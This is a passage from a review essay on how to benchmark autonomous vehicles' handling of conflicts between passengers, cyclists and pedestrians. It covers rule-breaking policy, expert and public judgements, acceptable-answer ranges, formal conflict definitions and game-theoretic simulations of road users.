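2. The AV predicts what would happen with each available manoeuvre, including the risks of obeying and of breaking a rule.
3. It chooses the manoeuvre with the highest score.
4. After an incident, the manufacturer uses the function to justify the choice, and the government can revise the function.

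The score would cover more than the final outcome. It could also include who acts, how they act, how others perceive their actions and how events develop over time. Two manoeuvres that both end without a crash could therefore receive different scores, for instance if one frightened a pedestrian.

The proposal resembles the weighted cost that many planners already minimise, except that legislators would set the values. It is hard to assess further because Reed and colleagues do not supply a function. They also argue that AI cannot learn human values from examples or feedback, which looks less convincing now that DriveJudge, for example, usually agrees with human annotators about which driving is reasonable. But agreeing with annotators does not give an AV public permission to break the law, so the argument for involving legislators remains.

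Koopman and Widen take the opposing view that AVs should obey traffic law as it stands, and that manufacturers who find a law too restrictive should lobby to change it. Tesla had to recall software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Koopman and Widen expect that the public would object to automated law-breaking even if rolling stops reduced rear-end crashes overall. The manufacturer could also be liable for negligence if the car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

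Human drivers break minor rules, usually without consequences, because the police rarely see it happen and often let drivers off with a warning. An AV records its speed and position all the time. As Reed and colleagues point out, this makes every small infringement identifiable, and the authorities would have to decide whether to prosecute them all.

Strict legality should also make AVs more predictable, but it doesn't always do so. Reed and colleagues cite research by Goodall in which AVs were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven cars to be struck from behind. Goodall suspected that where and when they stopped at junctions was part of the reason. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a junction may not be ready for a full stop. (Waymo's more recent figures, which count only crashes with injuries, show fewer front-to-rear crashes than the human benchmark.)

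The two approaches give the same answer in several everyday conflicts:

| Possible reason to break a rule | European recommendation | Strict legality |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger is late and stuck behind a slow cyclist | No | No |
| Passenger would save time at an empty stop sign | No | No |
| Branch blocks the lane | No, unless waiting is unsafe | No |
| Crossing the line is the only way to miss a fallen cyclist | Yes | Only if the law allows it |
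| Ambulance needs the AV to mount the kerb | Yes | Only if the law allows it |

Even the last two answers may coincide, because laws often contain exceptions for emergencies. In Britain, for example, a driver who goes onto a footpath to save a life has a legal defence. Koopman and Widen also accept that an AV may have to depart from normal road use to let an emergency vehicle through. They disagree with Bonnefon and colleagues mainly about how much discretion the AV should have when the law has no suitable exception.

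The branch is a difficult case for both approaches, since most people would drive round it. Bonnefon and colleagues mention "other ethical basic interests" besides safety, which might cover a passenger stranded overnight, but probably not one delayed by five minutes. Changing the law seems better than expecting each manufacturer to decide how long a delay justifies breaking it. Until then, a benchmark should list the permitted breaches, the accepted reasons for them and the country whose law applies.

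### Who should set the values?

If governments don't set these values, manufacturers will, and two brands may treat the same cyclist differently. Reed and colleagues report that AV developers want clear guidance and would rather not make such decisions alone. They propose that an international body define the framework and that each country choose its own values, with an elected minister accountable for them. An AV would switch to another country's values at the border. Manufacturers could still make their cars feel comfortable or sporty within those limits.

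Another proposal is an "ethical knob" that lets the passenger choose an altruistic, impartial or egoistic setting. Reed and colleagues reject it because the passenger's choice could cause a pedestrian's death. Manufacturers would also have to decide what "impartial" means in practice.

Public bodies may well be slow to define benchmarks. In 2020 Bonnefon and colleagues asked policymakers to define standard benchmarks in the long term. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 still lack numerical thresholds for driving behaviour. Waymo alone drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver before those rules could take effect.

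Public bodies may also be vague. At a European conference in 2021, all respondents to an online poll agreed that AVs should put safety before comfort and travel time. Taken literally, this would require AVs to pass every blocked crosswalk at walking pace. Engineers need to know how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, which the poll did not measure.

Governments can make precise choices when they have to. When legislators set a speed limit, they choose an exact number that balances travel time against safety, and they take responsibility for it although many drivers disagree. Governments can also start with a few common situations, such as how much room to give a cyclist, without waiting for a complete ethical goal function.

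Disclosure does not have to wait for legislation. Bonnefon and colleagues want manufacturers to state, in the short term, which benchmarks they use for comparison. The designers of a conflict benchmark could likewise publish whose interests they count, what weights they use and which rule-breaking they allow. A government could then adopt or replace those choices, and critics could object to specific ones.

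If a test's details are disclosed, manufacturers may design for the test. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) notes that Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that rates new cars, announces its test procedures in advance and that manufacturers plan for them. The paper warns that a system tuned to standard dummies might not react as well to real pedestrians, whose clothes and appearance vary. A benchmark could avoid much of this problem by publishing its values and scoring rule while varying the exact scenarios.

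### What existing standards make testable

ISO 39003, a standard published in 2023, directly addresses the ethics of AV safety. It offers guidance on what designers should consider and how they can check that they have done so. But it does not prescribe which decisions an AV should make, so it has no pass mark for how an AV handles the cyclist on the no-passing road.

Other standards leave the ethical questions to their users. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262, on the safety of vehicle electronics, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, lets whoever writes a safety case define "safe". Their own proposed definitions would add limits on patterns of harm, such as a shift of risk to pedestrians.

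UN Regulation 157 and the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles have a similar gap. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how, in practice, a manufacturer could address anything beyond net accident statistics under these regulations.

The requirement that no group end up worse off is the closest to having a usable standard. Researchers have agreed on the RAVE checklist, a set of good practices for comparing AV crash rates with those of human drivers, and Waymo reports that the checklist is being developed into an international standard. The checklist could make comparisons for cyclists or pedestrians more reliable, but only after the AVs have driven enough miles among them.

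## Who decides which manoeuvre counts as right?

A conflict benchmark needs a reference answer for each scenario. Its designers can base that answer on the law, expert opinion, public opinion or what drivers do, or they can include only cases on which nearly everyone agrees. These sources conflict on the no-passing road. To obey the solid lines, the AV must stay behind the cyclist, but most experts who expressed a preference would have it overtake, and the human driver in the original video overtook.

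### The law and observed driving

Legislators have the authority to settle disagreements about which manoeuvre is right, and engineers can look up their decisions. The August 2026 paper *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* stresses this political side. Companies that put AVs on the roads of San Francisco or Guangzhou have to consider criminal law, which philosophers can ignore when they discuss trolley cases.

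Traffic law often doesn't settle the point on which road users' interests conflict. A solid line determines which lane the AV may use, but not how closely or for how long it may follow a cyclist. A test based only on traffic law would score an AV that keeps its distance the same as one that crowds the cyclist, unless the law also set a following distance.

Observed driving fills such gaps, because drivers make these decisions every day. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that make driving decisions, takes its reference answers from what real drivers did, such as whether they changed lanes and in which direction. Reviewers then remove accidental inputs, unreasonable behaviour such as stopping abruptly when there is no obstacle, and illegal actions such as crossing a solid line.

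On the no-passing road, this procedure would discard every driver who overtook, so following would be the only manoeuvre left. NAVSIM's filter, by contrast, doesn't penalise an AV for breaking a rule that the recorded driver also broke. Both benchmarks take their options from human driving, but they could still give opposite verdicts on the same manoeuvre because their designers chose different filters.

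### Eighteen experts and thirteen reasons

The Delft interview study by Suryana and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to get an answer from experts. It starts from the tracking condition, which requires an automated system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people it affects. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against a manoeuvre, such as safety, legality or saving time. Engineers need to know which reasons are relevant before they can apply the condition.

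The researchers invited 35 experts, some from their own professional networks and others recommended by earlier interviewees. Eighteen agreed to take part, twelve from universities and six from industry. Seven were in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, human factors and ethics, but only one specialised in the legal aspects of AVs.

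Before hearing about the cyclist, the interviewees explained what AVs should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects mattered. Suryana and colleagues coded the answers independently, discussed their differences and arrived at thirteen categories of reasons. The last column below shows how many experts the preprint names under each category.

| Category of reasons | Example from the interviews | Experts |
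|---|---|---|
| Human interaction management | Slow down visibly so that pedestrians know the car is yielding | 9 |
| Risk minimisation and safety assurance | Keep extra distance where something blocks the view | 8 |
| Regulatory compliance | Follow traffic rules, as a predictable "good driver" would | 6 |
| Fairness and equality | Give pedestrians and car occupants the same consideration | 6 |
| Social legitimacy | Drive courteously and avoid seeming to threaten anyone | 5 |
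| Comfort and user experience | Brake and merge smoothly | 4 |
| Efficiency and trip optimisation | Avoid needless stops; respect a passenger's wish to get home sooner | 3 |
| Cultural and norm adaptation | Yield as local people do | 2 |
| Environmental responsibility | Keep traffic flowing to reduce emissions | 1 |
| User and public acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers will accept over time | 1 |
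| Continuous vehicle control | Monitor the surroundings throughout the journey | 1 |
| Driver and system vigilance | Do not rely on a supervising human to stay alert | 1 |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing over | 1 |

These numbers don't measure how many experts care about each category, because the questions were open and an expert who never mentioned emissions may still care about them. Five of the thirteen categories also come from just three people. The list is more useful for checking what a benchmark leaves out. NAVSIM's score, for example, has no term for courtesy, fairness or making the car's intentions clear to a pedestrian.

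### What the experts said about the cyclist

Suryana and colleagues then showed the experts the video of the slow cyclist and asked them to predict what the traffic participants would do next. Some answered that the AV would follow the cyclist, because its engineers had programmed it to obey the law or because staying behind was safer. Others expected it to overtake, often for a reason that had little to do with its software. Five said that a human driver would lose patience and take over.

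The written description mentions only a passenger, so those five may have pictured a different kind of vehicle from the others. Suryana and colleagues noticed that experts who assumed nobody could take over gave additional reasons for what the AV should do, such as emissions and public acceptance.

Some experts also volunteered what the AV *should* do. The preprint names seven of them:

| What the AV should do | Experts | Main reasons |
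|---|---|---|
| Overtake across the solid lines | 6 | Smoother traffic, less stress for the cyclist, less frustration for passengers and drivers |
| Follow the cyclist | 1 (the legal specialist) | Engineers should program AVs to obey traffic rules |

Later work that uses the experts' answer to test language models reports a "clear majority" for overtaking. Six of the seven experts who expressed a preference favoured overtaking, but those six were only a third of the eighteen interviewed. Even if the seven were a random sample of AV experts, this split would be compatible with true support anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%. They were not a random sample, because people who think an AV is behaving foolishly may be more likely to say so without being asked.

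One of the six is also hard to classify. Expert 11 appears among those who favoured overtaking for the sake of comfort and public acceptance, but elsewhere the preprint describes the same expert as an advocate of strict rule-following on principle. In the interviews, participants ranked the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker, and then three possible manoeuvres. These rankings could have settled such doubts, but the preprint leaves their analysis to future work.

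The experts' reasons are more informative than the count. Experts on both sides cited safety, with one wanting the AV to avoid a risky manoeuvre and another wanting it to avoid disrupting traffic. Cyclists' comfort counted in favour of overtaking. A reference answer without reasons would not show that two experts who both put safety first can recommend opposite manoeuvres.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts regarded safety as non-negotiable and legality as conditional. They derive three guidelines for AVs:

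1. Always give priority to safety.
2. Where strict compliance would obstruct legitimate values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, prefer the pragmatic action, provided that safety is fully maintained.
3. Obey the law by default, but allow limited departures when a rule conflicts with a higher-priority value.

The Delft guidelines contradict the European expert group's recommendations, under which comfort and efficiency do not justify breaking a rule. An AV that crossed the line only because its passenger was late could pass a test based on the Delft guidelines but would fail one based on the European recommendations.

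"Fully maintained" is also hard to apply, because driving in the oncoming lane always adds some risk. One interviewee remarked that an AV that prioritised zero risk might never move. To turn "non-negotiable" into a test, someone has to specify how much extra risk is negligible.

Other experts have taken a stricter view of rules. *All things equal* (2025) reports interviews in which AV experts responded to trolley problems, and ten of them considered obeying the rules paramount. One argued that AVs could not "invent" new rules just because the technology was new. The different stakes may explain the contrast with the Delft study. In a trolley case, the rules help to determine which person had a right to be where they were, whereas on the no-passing road, with the other lane empty, breaking the rule may harm nobody. If so, experts' views on obeying the rules in one type of scenario are a poor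 guide to their views in another.

### Commonsense tests

A benchmark can avoid much of this disagreement by starting with situations that few people find hard. Julian De Freitas, Andrea Censi and colleagues (2021) propose this in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*. They want to test an AV's common sense as part of testing its knowledge of the road rules.

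De Freitas and colleagues keep the diagnostic idea behind trolley dilemmas, which is to put a car in a revealing situation and look at how it behaves. But they substantially change the premises. As *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* recounts, the designers of the Moral Machine acknowledged that they presented both the people involved and the fatal outcomes as completely certain. The following invented item shows what changes when those premises go:

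| | Moral Machine dilemma | Commonsense item |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The car is about to kill somebody | A parked delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid line |
| Options | Stay on course or swerve | Wait, edge forward for a better view, pass slowly, pass at full speed |
| Information | Everything is certain | The van may hide a pedestrian |
| What the examiner checks | Who dies | Whether the car looks before it moves, slows down, leaves room and eventually gets past |

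People who disagree about whose life an automated vehicle should save can still agree on how it should get past a stopped van. Passing at full speed endangers any pedestrian hidden by the van to save a few seconds, and waiting indefinitely behind an unattended van helps nobody. Agreement is likely because each of these options greatly disadvantages someone while barely benefiting anyone else. An examiner can therefore reject both without deciding exactly how to weigh one person's time against another's safety.

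De Freitas and colleagues use the acronym SPRUCE for the qualities they want in an AV. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, it stands for safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. "Uniform" means that the car treats similar situations alike, which an examiner could check by replacing the van with a fallen branch. It would be harder to say whether the situation is still similar with a slow cyclist in the van's place, since the cyclist is moving and can be frightened.

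They also describe driving priorities as a ranking, for example with safety first, road rules second and the flow of traffic third. A sensible driver must still know when to depart from a rule and by how much, and most of the difficulty lies in making that judgement. Applied strictly, the ranking would keep the AV behind the van for ever, because the rule against crossing the line ranks above the flow of traffic.

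The proposal is only a starting point for a benchmark. Researchers would still have to ask people about each item and keep only those on which nearly everyone agrees. The remaining items would make a good minimum standard, but this selection would remove many real conflicts of interest, perhaps including the cyclist case. An AV could pass every item and still favour its passenger whenever the right answer was open to dispute.

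### What happens when researchers ask the public

The public has a claim to be heard because it shares the road with AVs, but people's answers depend heavily on how researchers put the question. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (2022) cites a survey of trolley problems in which 89% of respondents said they would sacrifice one person to save five, but only 12% would do so by pushing someone off a bridge.

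Answers also change when outcomes are uncertain. In *How should autonomous cars drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues found that people judging an AV under risk prefer a default of staying in the lane and braking. This preference can persist even when swerving would cause less harm on average. Participants in Krügel and Uhl's German survey also did not minimise the overall risk. Neither result supports a reference answer that simply minimises expected harm.

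In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent experiment on ordinary driving. They varied three features of short stories about human drivers: whether the driver was a good or bad person, whether they kept or broke a traffic rule, and whether the journey ended safely or in a minor collision. In one story, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school meets a yellow light and either stops or speeds up to beat the red.

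In the first study, 457 professional ethicists rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. About half read the stories and the others watched them as computer-generated videos.

| Comparison | Average rating, text | Average rating, video |
|---|---|---|
| Good driver / bad driver | 5.0 / 4.0 | 6.0 / 2.3 |
| Rule kept / rule broken | 3.8 / 5.2 | 4.9 / 3.3 |
| No collision / collision | 5.5 / 3.5 | 4.2 / 4.1 |

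The ethicists who read the stories rated rule-breaking more favourably than rule-keeping, while those who watched the videos did the reverse. Collisions clearly affected the ratings only in the text version. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have regarded the offences as minor or justified, but they have no compelling explanation, and an earlier study with the same texts and a similar group had not found this reversal. Anyone who collects reference answers about rule-breaking should therefore show the same scenario in more than one format, since answers that differ between formats may reflect the format itself.

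The researchers also sorted most of the ethicists by the moral theory they favoured: 149 emphasised duties, 146 character and 142 consequences. Their preferred theory made no significant difference to how strongly the corresponding feature affected their ratings. Cecchini and colleagues see this convergence as support for building AVs on shared ethical judgements. The result is encouraging, but similar averages do not show that individuals agree about a particular manoeuvre. If half of each group approved of running the yellow light and half disapproved, the three groups would have the same average even though each was split.

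In a second study, 146 students watched five stories on a 360-degree screen. They preferred rule-keeping to rule-breaking (5.9 against 5.0 for personal acceptability) and safe journeys to collisions (5.8 against 5.1), but the driver's character again mattered most (7.1 against 3.8). They also rated behaviour as more acceptable to themselves than to society (5.7 against 5.2 on average). Asking people what is acceptable to them may therefore set a more lenient standard than asking what is acceptable to society.

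The influence of character is a problem for AV tests. Some of the stories portrayed very cruel people, which probably exaggerated the effect, but milder details could also sway a judge. If the passenger on the no-passing road were going to see a dying parent instead of to an important meeting, more people might approve of overtaking. Yet the cyclist would be in the same position, and the AV would probably not know why the passenger was travelling. Test designers should tell the judges only what the AV could know, or vary the passenger's story and measure how much it changes their judgements.

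People may also approve of behaviour they would not choose for themselves. Science News reported on research by Bonnefon's group in which people approved of cars that served the greater good, but the researchers warned that consumers would overwhelmingly choose cars that protected their own occupants. The Delft interviews include an everyday example. One expert explained that drivers know the rules but weigh the risk of breaking them against the need to be on time. A reference answer based on purchases or observed driving would favour the passenger more than one based on what people endorse for everybody.

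Moral judgements may vary between countries too. Both of Cecchini and colleagues' samples came largely from Western societies, and the Delft experts worked in only four countries. One expert pointed out that Dutch and American cyclists may behave differently at pedestrian crossings, although both want to avoid harm. Another warned that AVs should not copy dangerous local habits, such as ignoring the rules at roundabouts. A benchmark could accept local customs about who waits for whom but require the same minimum safety standard everywhere.

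### One right answer or several?

People disagree even when they see the same trajectories in the same format. *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021) is a dataset in which several annotators compared different ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenarios. According to *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark built on ranked driving rules, the median annotator agreed with the group's overall preference about 84% of the time. A planner that perfectly imitated the median annotator would therefore score about 84%. A planner that scored 90% would agree with the group more often than most annotators do, but it would not necessarily drive better.

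*ScenicRules* also adjusts the order of its rules separately for each scenario to try to match the crowd's choices more closely. In one case, the best fit ranked behaviour that others could easily interpret above rules that enhance safety. This is further evidence against using one fixed ranking for every situation. However, fitting a ranking to majority opinion is risky, because the crowd may have been wrong to care so little about safety there.

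Disagreement makes the number of judges important. Suppose that 70% of the public would prefer an AV to wait for a pedestrian and 30% would prefer it to go first. The chance that a randomly chosen panel reports the majority view depends on its size:

| Number of judges | Chance that most of them prefer waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 21 | 97% |

DriveCritic relied on a single annotator, a choice Song and colleagues justify by that person's more than five years of research experience in automated driving. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (October 2026), 21 participants compared pairs of trajectories in seven scenarios. They were not a representative sample, and they watched simplified videos from above so that they had the same information as the software. From that angle, it is difficult to judge how frightening a close pass would feel to a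 cyclist.

A larger panel makes the majority view more reliable, but 30% of people would still disagree with it. *CoLT-Drive* (September 2026) instead accepts several answers for scenes with unexpected obstacles. Its reference answer is a set of acceptable pairs of speed and lane decisions, such as keeping speed and staying in the lane. Three reviewers agreed on the sets and added more cautious alternatives where appropriate.

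*CoLT-Drive* also records how often the reviewers disagreed before discussing a scene, counting even one additional acceptable pair as a disagreement. They agreed less about road hazards, where both careful lane-keeping and steering round the hazard could be reasonable. The set of acceptable answers depends on who else is present, as it should in a test of conflicting interests. Each scene has a second version without the surrounding traffic, where more answers can be acceptable because the AV has more room.

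Another option is to drop the contested cases. When Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge on the DriveCritic pairs, they first removed those with no clear human preference. In many of the removed pairs, both trajectories were safe and almost equivalent, for example when the car stood still in one and crept forward in the other. They argue that a forced choice between equally good trajectories only adds noise to the labels.

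A split vote between two manoeuvres can mean that judges are indifferent or that they care a great deal and disagree. Removing the pair from the benchmark is sensible only in the first case. If five of ten judges want the AV to overtake for the passenger's sake and five want it to wait for the cyclist's sake, removing the pair would delete the kind of situation that a conflict benchmark exists to test. To separate the two cases, researchers could ask judges how strongly they hold their preference and whose interests decided it.

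For the cyclist, an acceptable range might look like this, with invented limits:

| Manoeuvre | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Follow 10 metres behind | Accept | Legal, and leaves the cyclist some space |
| Follow 2 metres behind | Reject | Burdens the cyclist without saving any time |
| Squeeze past within the lane | Reject | Endangers the cyclist to save the passenger time |
| Cross the line with a clear view and pass at 1.5 metres | Depends on the law and the test's policy on rule-breaking | The cyclist has room, but the AV breaks a rule |
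| Cross the line without a clear view | Reject | Endangers oncoming drivers, the passenger and the cyclist |

The legal specialist and the six experts who favoured overtaking could probably agree on four of the five rows. Their dispute would be limited to the other row, where the designers would have to state their policy openly. They could also add a time limit to the first row.

However, accepting a range of manoeuvres can conceal favouritism. Suppose a benchmark contains 40 scenarios in which it accepts both a manoeuvre that suits the passenger and one that suits somebody outside the car. An AV that chooses the passenger's option all 40 times gets full marks, and so does an AV that chooses it 20 times. Each of the first AV's choices is defensible on its own, but together they consistently favour the passenger over cyclists and pedestrians. A benchmark that accepts a range should therefore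 also report how often the AV chose the manoeuvre that suited each person.

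## How can a conflict be built into a test scenario?

A test can show whose interests an AV served only if the designers specify, for each scenario, whom the AV's driving affects and what those people want. They also have to list the manoeuvres open to the AV, along with the road layout, positions and speeds. They can then use a table like the one for the cut-in to check that no single manoeuvre is best for everybody.

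A difference of a few metres in the AV's starting position can determine whether a scenario contains a conflict. Suppose a pedestrian crosses a road where there is no marked crossing, entering the AV's path after one second and leaving it after three. The AV is five metres long and drives at 10 metres a second (36 km/h). If it starts more than 30 metres from the pedestrian's crossing point, it arrives after she has left its path. If it starts less than 5 metres away, it has passed before she gets there. One of them has to give way only if the AV starts between those distances. A scenario in which the AV starts 50 metres away therefore contains no conflict, although it looks almost the same on a diagram.

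### A formal definition of conflict

Rakow and colleagues' work on traffic conflicts builds on a definition from *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019). If two road users, A and B, know everything relevant about the situation, they are in conflict when all of these conditions hold:

1. A would achieve all its goals if B did what A asked.
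2. B would achieve all its goals if A did what B asked.
3. A and B cannot both achieve all their goals.

Damm and colleagues give the example of a two-lane motorway. Car A is heading for an obstacle in its lane, and a fast car B is approaching from behind in the other lane.

| Goal | A moves out, B brakes | A waits, B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither car crashes | Yes | Yes |
| A changes lane at once | Yes | No |
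| A drives fast | Yes | No |
| B drives fast | No | Yes |

Each car achieves all its goals in one column, but neither column has a "yes" in every row. To resolve the conflict, Damm and colleagues give each combination of goals a value and choose the achievable combination with the highest value. In this example they let B pass, because B is already in the fast lane. They say the values must reflect morals, ethics and the law, but they do not work out such values for real traffic, so their definition can identify a conflict without showing who should give way.

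It also treats each goal as either achieved or not, so a one-second delay and a one-minute delay both count as failing to drive fast unless the designers set a limit such as "arrive no more than ten seconds late".

Road users rarely know everything relevant, so Damm and colleagues also model what each road user believes. Suppose car A would let car B pass if B is fast, but would rather move out first if B is slow. A's radar indicates that B is fast, while its laser sensor indicates that B is slow. A may then detect a conflict that doesn't exist. Damm and colleagues propose that the cars first share their observations, then their plans, then their goals. If a conflict still remains, the cars negotiate over which goals to give up. In this example, B only needs to report its speed. A pedestrian can't send such a message, so an AV has to infer her intentions mostly from how she moves.

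The AV can also miss a real conflict. Rakow and colleagues describe a prototype that overtakes cyclists closely because it cannot detect their discomfort. Its designers could improve its perception, rule out close overtaking or make short travel times less important. Measuring only the gap between the AV and the cyclist would not show whether the AV lacked information or had the wrong priorities. Rerunning the scenario with the cyclist's level of discomfort sent from the simulator to the planner would help to separate the two explanations.

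To represent obligations to people who are not on the road, Rakow and colleagues add an imaginary agent whose goals stand for moral and social values. Like the lawmaker at the empty junction, this agent cannot stop the AV from doing anything. They do not specify how often an AV may ignore the agent before the AV counts as misaligned. One possible rule would require the AV to put the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance it drives.

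The same model can help designers find scenarios. They start with rough assumptions about what people value, and software searches for conflicts among the situations the model can reach. The designers show these conflicts to the people concerned and revise the assumptions. Cyclists might explain, for instance, that they mind splashing water as well as a narrow gap. Rakow and colleagues propose using the resulting scenarios as test cases, but have not yet tested an AV with them.

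### Why recorded road users are not enough

Many tests replay recorded traffic around the AV. This works badly when somebody has to give way, because the recording already contains the answer.

When a test replays pedestrians' recorded movements, as NAVSIM does, the pedestrians do not react to the AV. Suppose the human driver in one recording stopped and a pedestrian crossed. An AV that keeps going in the replay will run into her, although a real pedestrian would probably have hesitated or stepped back. In another recording, the driver kept going and the pedestrian waited for four seconds. If the AV stops for her, she still stands at the kerb for four seconds, so the AV loses time without saving her any. In both cases, the AV scores best by doing what the recorded driver did.

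Kumar (2026) argues in *Self-Driving Negotiator* that a fixed dataset cannot represent a negotiation, because the right action depends on how the other person reacted to the previous action. For example, a driver may creep forward to find out whether a pedestrian intends to wait. A recorded pedestrian does not react, so creeping forward does not reveal what she intends.

In a reactive simulation, the other road users respond to what the AV does. A typical run repeats these steps:

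1. The simulator gives the AV the positions and speeds of the others, but not their intentions.
2. The AV chooses an action, such as slowing down.
3. The simulated people observe the AV's movement and decide whether to go, wait or change their minds.
4. The simulator moves everyone forward by a fraction of a second.

Kumar's simulator updates the movements every 0.1 seconds and asks the AV for a decision every 0.5 seconds.

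The hard part is deciding how the simulated people should react. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes merging and crossing as interactions in which road users respond to each other, sometimes several times within a few seconds. Researchers still lack basic knowledge of how these interactions develop. Models from game theory and social psychology offer a starting point.

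### The crossing as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to pedestrians and cars at crosswalks.

The table below uses invented numbers and expresses every outcome in seconds, as Soni and Fox (2026) do in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. A road user who yields loses three seconds. The pedestrian and the AV each count a crash as a loss of 3 million seconds, or about five weeks.

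| | AV goes | AV yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | Each loses 3,000,000 | Pedestrian loses 0, AV loses 3 |
| **Pedestrian yields** | Pedestrian loses 3, AV loses 0 | Each loses 3 |

The pedestrian and the AV each do best by going if the other yields, and by yielding if the other goes. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which the pedestrian goes first and one in which the AV does, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other.

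If the pedestrian knows that the AV always yields, only the right-hand column is possible, so she loses nothing by going and three seconds by yielding. She will go, and so will everyone who arrives after her. If 20 people cross one after another, the AV waits for a minute. Engineers call this the "freezing robot problem". According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model yields to a human driver, who might be drunk or distracted, but goes ahead of a self-driving car.

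The prediction holds only if the pedestrian is far enough away for the AV to brake and knows that it is an AV. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that people may keep waiting while they cannot tell which cars are automated. It is also debatable whether the outcome would be bad. Millard-Ball suggests that cities could respond with fences and fines for jaywalking, or could welcome the chance to create streets for pedestrians. A benchmark that marks an AV down for waiting too long favors passengers over pedestrians.

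The order of decisions matters too. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a pedestrian who decides first, by comparing the car's arrival time with the 2.67 seconds she needs to cross. If the car is four seconds away, she has 1.33 seconds to spare. If it brakes and will now arrive in six seconds, she has 3.33. Braking early therefore makes her more likely to cross, so a simulated pedestrian has to notice when the AV slows down.

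Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) concluded in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* that if an AV and a pedestrian signal their intentions only through their positions, the best strategy for both includes a small chance of letting a collision happen. Using the values in the table, if the AV refuses to yield in one randomly chosen encounter out of a million, the pedestrian loses an average of 3,000,000 / 1,000,000, or three seconds, by going. She would lose the same amount by yielding, so she no longer gains by always going first.

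This reasoning assumes that pedestrians know the odds and respond to them. Suppose instead that pedestrians go in half of all encounters, whatever the AV does. Over a billion encounters, an AV that refused to yield once in a million times would hit about 500 of them. No regulator could accept that, and the UN rules forbid AVs from causing collisions.

Soni and Fox point out that a smaller but more frequent penalty, such as the AV coming uncomfortably close to pedestrians, could replace the threat of a collision. This is much safer, but it works by intimidating them. A benchmark that measured only collisions and the AV's progress would reward an AV for intimidating pedestrians.

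A test for the freezing problem would have to include a stream of pedestrians, some of whom have learned from earlier encounters that the AV gives way. A test with a single pedestrian cannot reveal the problem, because yielding once takes only three seconds.

### How much simulated drivers care about others

In the table above, the pedestrian and the AV care only about their own losses. Real drivers often give way when they don't have to. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, model this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone weighs another person's outcome against their own. They express it as an angle:

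utility = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other person's reward

Suppose a driver on a motorway can open a gap for a merging car. Doing so delays the driver by two seconds and saves the merging driver five. The driver opens the gap if the utility is positive.

| Orientation | Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | Utility of opening the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | −4.9 |
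| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | 5.0 |

A driver with an angle below about 22° keeps the gap closed, and one with a larger angle lets the other car in.

To estimate a real driver's angle, Schwarting and colleagues predict a trajectory for each possible angle and see which trajectory best fits the driver's movements. They tested this on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101.

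| Prediction method | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline: others simply keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| Game theory, all drivers egoistic | 0.95 |
| Game theory, best fixed angle for each driver | 0.82 |
| Game theory, angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came from the angle, not from game theory alone. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of.

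The angle may, however, describe what a driver is doing at the time rather than a lasting trait. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then egoistic again once the other car had merged. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises another objection, that avoiding a collision benefits both drivers and so does not fit neatly under either "own" or "other's" reward.

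These problems matter less in a simulation, where the designers choose the angle and can state how they count collisions. They could run the same merge with a prosocial driver and then with an egoistic one. Schwarting and colleagues cite studies in which about half of people were prosocial and about 40% individualistic, which suggests a realistic mix of drivers.

Engineers can also give the AV itself an angle. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses values between 0° and 90° so that an AV will yield to a pedestrian when necessary. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could set the AV's angle, or that the AV could become more competitive when merging. Letting users set the angle resembles the "ethical knob" that Reed and colleagues reject. The formula makes the choice of angle explicit but does not determine which angle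 an AV ought to have.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Designers need to compare simulated pedestrians with real ones before using them to judge an AV. If the simulated pedestrians step in front of cars for no reason, the AV loses points for their mistakes, and if they jump out of the way too readily, it can push past them without being penalised.

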